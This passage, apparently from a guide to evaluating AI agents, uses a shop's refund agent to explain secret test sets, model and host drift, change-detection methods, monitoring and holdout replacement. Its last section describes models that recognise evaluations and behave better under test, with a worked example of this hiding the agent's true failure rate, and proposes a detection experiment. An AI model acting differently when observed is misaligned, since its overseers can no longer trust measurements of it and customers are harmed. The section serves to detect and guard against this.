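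The study found that older and smaller benchmarks tended to be more saturated, so people who run leaderboards cannot rely on secrecy alone to keep a test informative for years. The refund team, however, would be happy with a test that every version passes, as long as the passes are genuine.

### What secrecy costs

The clearest drawback of keeping test items private is that errors in them go uncorrected. OpenAI could illustrate the faults in SWE-bench Verified with tasks that anyone can check. If those tasks had been private, their owner might have kept reporting wrong scores, and no outsider could have pointed out that a test required a function name the task description never mentioned.

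Outsiders also cannot repeat the measurement. Ganhotra gives the example of the GPT-5.5 launch announcement, in which OpenAI reported a score of 73.1% on an internal coding benchmark, up from 68.5% for the previous model. OpenAI did not include results for competitors or describe how it had built or checked the benchmark. The improvement may be real, but customers have to trust OpenAI's report of it.

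Al-Lawati and colleagues note that constantly replacing test items takes a lot of work and makes it hard to compare scores over time, and that rewriting leaked items tends to make them less useful. They propose publishing tests in a form that models can answer but not learn from. When a model reads a question, it stores intermediate results for each token. Benchmark makers would publish those results instead of the text. A model could continue from them to an answer, but ordinary training needs the text. The stored results work only with the model that produced them, so someone would have to translate them for every other model. The method also requires that nobody can reconstruct the question from the stored results. It is still a proposal, so teams can't yet use it to test upcoming releases.

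The holder of a private test set can reduce these drawbacks without making the items public. Ganhotra asks that every score, including internal ones, come with an audit trail that shows how people reviewed the tasks, what hidden requirements the tests have, how the holder checked for leakage, and how the system scored on any cleaner part of the set. An outside reviewer could also read the items under a confidentiality agreement.

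Someone from the shop's legal or customer-service staff could do this for the refund team by checking a random sample of the holdout against the refund policy before each release test. Once the old holdout is added to the tuning set, the developers can look for remaining errors in it, and the keeper can then check whether any of those errors would have changed the release decision.

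## What makes a measured failure rate go out of date?

If the refund agent passes its release test in March with a 5% failure rate, it may still fail more often by June, even though the team has not edited anything. The provider may have changed how it serves the model, a tool may return different data, or customers may be asking for different things. An updated model may also have become better at recognising tests, and so behave better in them than elsewhere. Testers call such changes drift. A hosted grader can drift too, so the team reruns it on labelled conversations from time to time.

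### Changes in the served model

In the best-known early example, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy at recognising prime numbers differed by up to 60% between versions. The versions had separate names, so a developer could have kept using the March one until the provider withdrew it.

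A model can also get worse while its name stays the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025. From 5 August, one bug sent 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. The other two bugs came from deployments on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other could make the software drop the most probable token.

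Anthropic's evaluations did not catch the problem. The company says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The first bug was also hard to detect from failure rates. If a model fails 5% of the time normally and 20% of the time on the wrong server, misrouting 0.8% of requests raises the overall rate only to 5.12%. A before-and-after comparison would need more than half a million trials on each side to detect that change. With 16% misrouted, the rate is 7.4%, which takes about 1,600 trials on each side to detect, but misrouting stayed at that level for only an hour.

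The bug also affected users unevenly, which the average didn't show. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had a run of bad answers while others had none. Results from test trials that reach the same server are correlated for the same reason, so the team should treat those trials as a cluster.

The strongest evidence that a model's responses can change over the long term under a fixed name comes from *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026), a bias test that had models decide how much to invest in a start-up and varied only the founder's name and university. The same dated version of GPT-4.1 answered 5,400 identical prompts in September 2025 and again in September 2026. Its preference for founders from elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and was 0.38 five weeks later. A joint test of nine such effects found a change (p = 0.005),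 but none of the nine was individually significant after correction for multiple tests and for the small number of names. Something in the service probably changed, but the study cannot show what, and its 2025 records don't include the model name that the server returned.

### The same model from different hosts

Several companies may host the same open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). Some compress it by storing its numbers in 8 bits instead of 16, which makes it cheaper to run. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 services that offer gpt-oss-120B. On average, the six that used 8-bit numbers scored 5.5 points lower than the other 13 on the maths benchmark MATH-500 and 9 points lower on the AIME 2025 competition, where 9 points is less than three problems.

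Hosts differ in more than precision. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) reports a test in which a small Llama model sorted 1,000 support tickets at two hosts. The second host documented a higher precision. With examples in the prompt, accuracy was 25.5% at the first host and 40.9% at the second, partly because far fewer of the second host's answers were in a format the program could not read. Without examples, accuracy was 37.8% at the first host and 31.9% at the second. A Qwen model scored almost the same at both.

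*DiFR* (2025) found clear differences among five public services running Llama 3.1 8B, but notes that harmless choices, such as a different template for formatting conversations, could also explain them. In *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026), changing the software that runs the model often moved benchmark accuracy by several points, though the order of the models stayed the same in 19 of 20 comparisons. If the refund team moves to a cheaper host, it should therefore run the full release test again, even if the model's name stays the same.

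### Changes around the model

In spring 2026, users complained that Claude had become worse at programming. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model:

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April |
| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April |
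| Instruction to write shorter messages | 16 April | 20 April |

The instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one of them. The changes affected the coding product Claude Code, the Claude Agent SDK (a toolkit for building agents) and another product, but not the API developers use to call the model directly. Two companies using the same model could therefore have had different experiences, depending on whose harness they used.

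The deletion bug began only after a session had been idle for more than an hour. A test that runs every trial in a new session without a break would never have triggered the bug, however many trials it included. Customers do leave a chat and return later, so the refund team should include some interrupted conversations in its tests.

Changes to the shop's own systems can also make a measured failure rate go out of date. If someone switches the order database from day-first to month-first dates, the agent may misjudge the 30-day limit even though the model and prompt have not changed.

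### Running the old version beside the new one

If the team compares a new version tested in June with an old one tested in March, it cannot tell the effect of its edit from drift. The remedy has four steps:

1. Pin whatever can be pinned: a dated model version, the harness, the tools, the settings and the grader. Record the date and the model name returned with every trial.
2. Keep an anchor set, a fixed group of requests with saved copies of the order records, and use it to test the old version at release.
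3. When a new version is ready, run both versions on the anchor set over the same hours, in random order.
4. Compare the old version's two results to measure drift, and compare the two versions' current results to measure the effect of the edit.

Suppose the anchor set has 1,000 requests that nobody uses for tuning:

| | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 50 failures (5.0%) | 70 failures (7.0%) |
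| New version | – | 72 failures (7.2%) |

The new version is 2.2 points worse than the March result, so it would fail a gate with a two-point margin. But the old version also became 2.0 points worse between March and June, so the edit accounts for only 0.2 points. If the old version's March and June results differ on 70 requests, the paired formula gives an interval of 0.4 to 3.6 points for the drift. If the two versions' June results differ on 60 requests, the interval for the edit is −1.3 to 1.7 points, and the new version passes.

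Neither version now meets the shop's absolute limit, which requires an upper bound below 8%. Holding back the new version would not help, since the old one has an upper bound of 8.8%. The team has to find the cause of the drift or limit the refunds that the agent can grant by itself.

The order of the trials matters because a service can change within hours. In Facchini's study, GPT-5.6 Sol's preference for elite universities rose from 0.27 to 0.42 standard deviations between the first and second halves of one run, though this could be chance. In a run of Claude Fable 5.1, the first five repetitions took 48 minutes and the other 20 took 18 minutes, which suggests the service changed partway through. If the refund team ran the old version in the morning and the new one in the afternoon, it could mistake such a change for the effect of its edit.

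Customers cannot always pin a model version. All nine providers examined in *Silent Updates* (2026) offer dated or otherwise versioned names, but only five document a version that customers can pin, and only two publish a central list of which version each general name currently stands for. Relying on a general name can be risky because the version behind it can change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice through a general name, two months apart, and that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed by the second test.

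Even a pinned model version eventually becomes unavailable. Of the four models that Facchini tested in September 2025, only one was available by the same route a year later. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash in August 2026 and by 8 October was sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Some providers promise no notice, and others promise up to six months. The team can run the old and new models side by side only while both are available, so it should compare them as soon as a replacement appears.

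A third system can help find the cause of drift. The team could run a small open-weight model on its own computer with the same tools and grader, and never update it. If that model also starts to fail more often, the provider is probably not to blame, and the team should check the order database, the tools and the grader.

### An alarm on the anchor set

The team doesn't have to wait for a new version to look for drift. It can run the current version on 200 anchor requests every week, at a cost of about $6 if each trial costs three cents, and raise an alarm if there are too many failures. Suppose the normal failure rate is 5%, so that a typical week has ten failures. The table compares two alarm levels:

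| Alarm level | False alarms | Average wait to detect a rise to 8% |
|---|---|---|
| 17 failures | one every 42 weeks | 2.3 weeks |
| 20 failures | one every 7 years | 5.6 weeks |

These figures assume that all requests are equally hard. If most are easy and a few are hard, the weekly count varies less and false alarms are rarer. No alarm level avoids both false alarms and delay, but more requests per week would reduce both. When an alarm sounds, the team can repeat the run before it investigates, since a false alarm will rarely recur.

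A method called CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, is better at finding small, lasting changes. Each week the team adds the number of failures above a reference value, here 13, to a running total that never falls below zero:

new total = max(0, old total + failures − 13)

If an agent fails 15, 14, 16 and 15 times in four successive weeks, no single week reaches the alarm level of 17, but the running total of failures above 13 a week rises to 2, 3, 6 and then 8. To choose the total that triggers an alarm, the team can simulate an unchanged agent and see how often each possible total would cause a false alarm.

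*RADE* (2026) suggests also measuring the share of requests whose outcome differs between two versions, which can reveal changes that cancel out in the average. But even an unchanged agent would give different results on about 6% of the refund team's original 50 items. Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that a single version gave different results on repeated runs 2.8% or 7.0% of the time. The team should measure this normal level of disagreement first, then look for an increase.

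Recording results by type of request can also help detect changes in a model. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes drift in a Claude model under an identifier that Anthropic documents as fixed. One component of the measured bias halved while a related one stayed the same, so a single summary score could have missed the change.

Much cheaper tests can detect that a service has changed, but not whether its failure rate has changed. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a model the letter "x", ask for one token, and record the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These vary slightly between identical requests, so a permutation test compares two groups of responses. It shuffles the responses between the groups many times and counts how often the shuffled groups differ at least as much as the original groups.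 In experiments on small models, the method could detect one extra training step. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly testing would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $332 for a test that uses 100 algebra questions.

The researchers monitored 189 services for more than four months. An hourly test at the 5% level would give more than 400 false alarms a year for each service, so they flagged a change only when the difference was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none in OpenAI's 19 services. No provider confirmed a change, so the numbers of false alarms and missed changes are unknown.

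Many providers do not reveal token probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes in their models, using prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely next token. At a temperature near zero, a tiny change in the model can break the tie and visibly alter the answers. The method finds such prompts by sending many random inputs three times each and keeping those whose answers vary. These prompts are sent again later and the results compared. This costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier methods that use only text.

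These tests are so sensitive that a harmless change, such as a new type of chip, can also set them off. They work best as a trigger for an extra run of the anchor set, which shows whether the agent now makes more mistakes with refunds.

### When customers ask for different things

An anchor set's requests stay the same, so it cannot reveal a change in what customers ask. A system's results can also get worse even if the system doesn't change. The flight-delay programs that coding agents had tuned on 2006 data lost two thirds of their gain on flights from 2007.

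If only the mix of requests changes, the team can correct its old measurement without running any new trials. Suppose the release test had 1,500 requests of two types:

| Type of request | Requests | Failures | Failure rate | Share in March | Share in June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1,200 | 24 | 2% | 80% | 60% |
| Claims an earlier promise | 300 | 51 | 17% | 20% | 40% |

Weighting each type's rate by its share gives the overall rate:

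March: 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 17% = 5.0%

June: 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 17% = 8.0%

The new estimate is less precise because it depends more on the 300 requests with a claimed promise. To get its standard error, the team squares each type's share, multiplies the square by p(1 − p)/n for that type, adds the results and takes the square root. The 95% margin grows from 1.1 to 1.8 points. A team that expects one type of request to become more common should include extra examples of it in the test and give them less weight when calculating today's rate.

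A change in the mix can also reverse a comparison between two versions. Suppose a new version fails on 1% of plain requests and 20% of those with a claimed promise. With the March mix, it fails less often than the old version (4.8% against 5.0%), but with the June mix it fails more often (8.6% against 8.0%). Gao and colleagues saw a related effect when they ranked 78 model services on a combination of speed, price, quality and reliability. Seven of the top ten for chat dropped out of the top ten when the ranking used weights suited to systems that search documents before answering.

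Reweighting assumes that the failure rate within each type has stayed the same. It won't work for a type of request that the test did not include. If 5% of the June requests are of a new type, the overall rate could be from 7.6% to 12.6%. The team has to read recent conversations to notice the new type, then test the agent on it.

### Replacing an old holdout

The team also has to replace its holdout regularly, since developers learn from it and items may leak. A new set may be harder or easier than the old one, so a rise in the failure rate might only reflect the change of items. To keep the figures comparable, the team can run the same versions on both sets during the same days:

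| | Old set | New set | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 7 | 5.0% | 6.4% | 1.4 points |
| Version 8 | 6.2% | 7.8% | 1.6 points |

The new set is about 1.5 percentage points harder. If version 9 later fails on 5.5% of the new set, that corresponds to about 4.0% on the old one, so the team can continue its progress chart without a false jump. The conversion is approximate because version 9 might fail on different requests. Testing more versions on both sets would show how much the difference varies.

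Repeated trials are worth running here because the comparison concerns only these two sets of items. With 1,500 items in each set and an intraclass correlation of 0.74, each difference has a margin of error of just under one point with one trial per item, and about 0.3 points with ten.

Versions that the team selected using the old test set tend to score too high on it, which makes the new set look harder than it is. The comparison should therefore include systems that nobody tuned or chose using either set, such as the open-weight model on the team's own computer. It also has to use the same grader throughout.

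The converted figure is useful for tracking progress over several years, but it isn't necessary for the release decision, because the gate runs both versions on the same new requests. If the new set is harder because customers' requests have become harder, its unconverted figure is the one that describes what customers now experience.

### Monitoring after release

Official guidance on monitoring is still at an early stage. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, NIST AI 800-4, March 2026) draws on three workshops and 87 papers. It divides monitoring into six areas: whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure is reliable, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the law, and how it affects society more widely.

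The refund agent's failure rate belongs to the first of these. Here Rao and colleagues report that practitioners have trouble detecting drift, setting baselines and deciding how large a deviation should trigger action. Correct labels for live conversations are often late, expensive or unavailable. They also leave open how often to monitor, and whether to monitor on a schedule or in response to events. Their report is a survey of problems, so a team that wants a procedure or a numerical threshold has to supply its own.

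Facchini argues for a new audit whenever the model changes, rather than at fixed intervals. This makes sense for changes that a provider announces, but it would have missed the Anthropic bugs of 2025, which went unannounced because nobody had noticed them. The refund team needs both scheduled tests and tests triggered by changes. It can run the anchor set weekly and repeat the full test whenever the provider announces a new model or the shop changes a tool.

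The team should also have people grade a random sample of live conversations each month. With 200 conversations the margin is again about three points, so this is a slow way to detect small changes, but it is the only one of these checks that includes new kinds of request. The team will need to protect customers' privacy. Anthropic says its privacy controls, which limit engineers' access to conversations, made its bugs harder to investigate.

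### When a model recognises a test

A live sample also checks whether the agent behaves differently in tests. Rao and colleagues report findings that some models detect when they are being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that these models act differently in ordinary use. They also cite warnings that a model could deliberately appear cooperative when observed. They don't measure how common this is, and a model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently.

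If it does change the model's behaviour, the effect on a measured rate could be large. Suppose the refund agent recognises 60% of test requests and fails on 1% of those, but fails 6% of the time when it takes a request to be real. The test shows

0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 6% = 3.0%

while customers experience 6%. If an updated model recognises 90% of the tests, the measured rate falls to 1.5% and seems to have halved, although nothing has improved for customers. Running the old and new versions side by side would not reveal this, because the two versions recognise tests at different rates.

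The team can look for the problem by comparing failure rates in the test and in live conversations, using the same graders and weighting both to the same mix of requests. If the agent fails on 3% of test requests and 6% of live ones, the test is unrealistic in some way. The agent may recognize the test, or real customers may be more persistent than the scripted ones.

An experiment can separate these explanations. The team takes 500 real requests and makes two copies of each. One copy has obvious signs of a test, such as an order number beginning with "TEST" and a customer called John Doe, and the other has realistic details. The team runs the copies in random order and applies the paired test. If the agent fails more often on the realistic copies, the signs are affecting its behaviour, and the team should remove them from its holdout. If the results are the same, the agent may still be reacting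 to something both copies share, such as a database with only one order. The team can then copy more of the live system into the test and see whether the gap between test and live failure rates closes.
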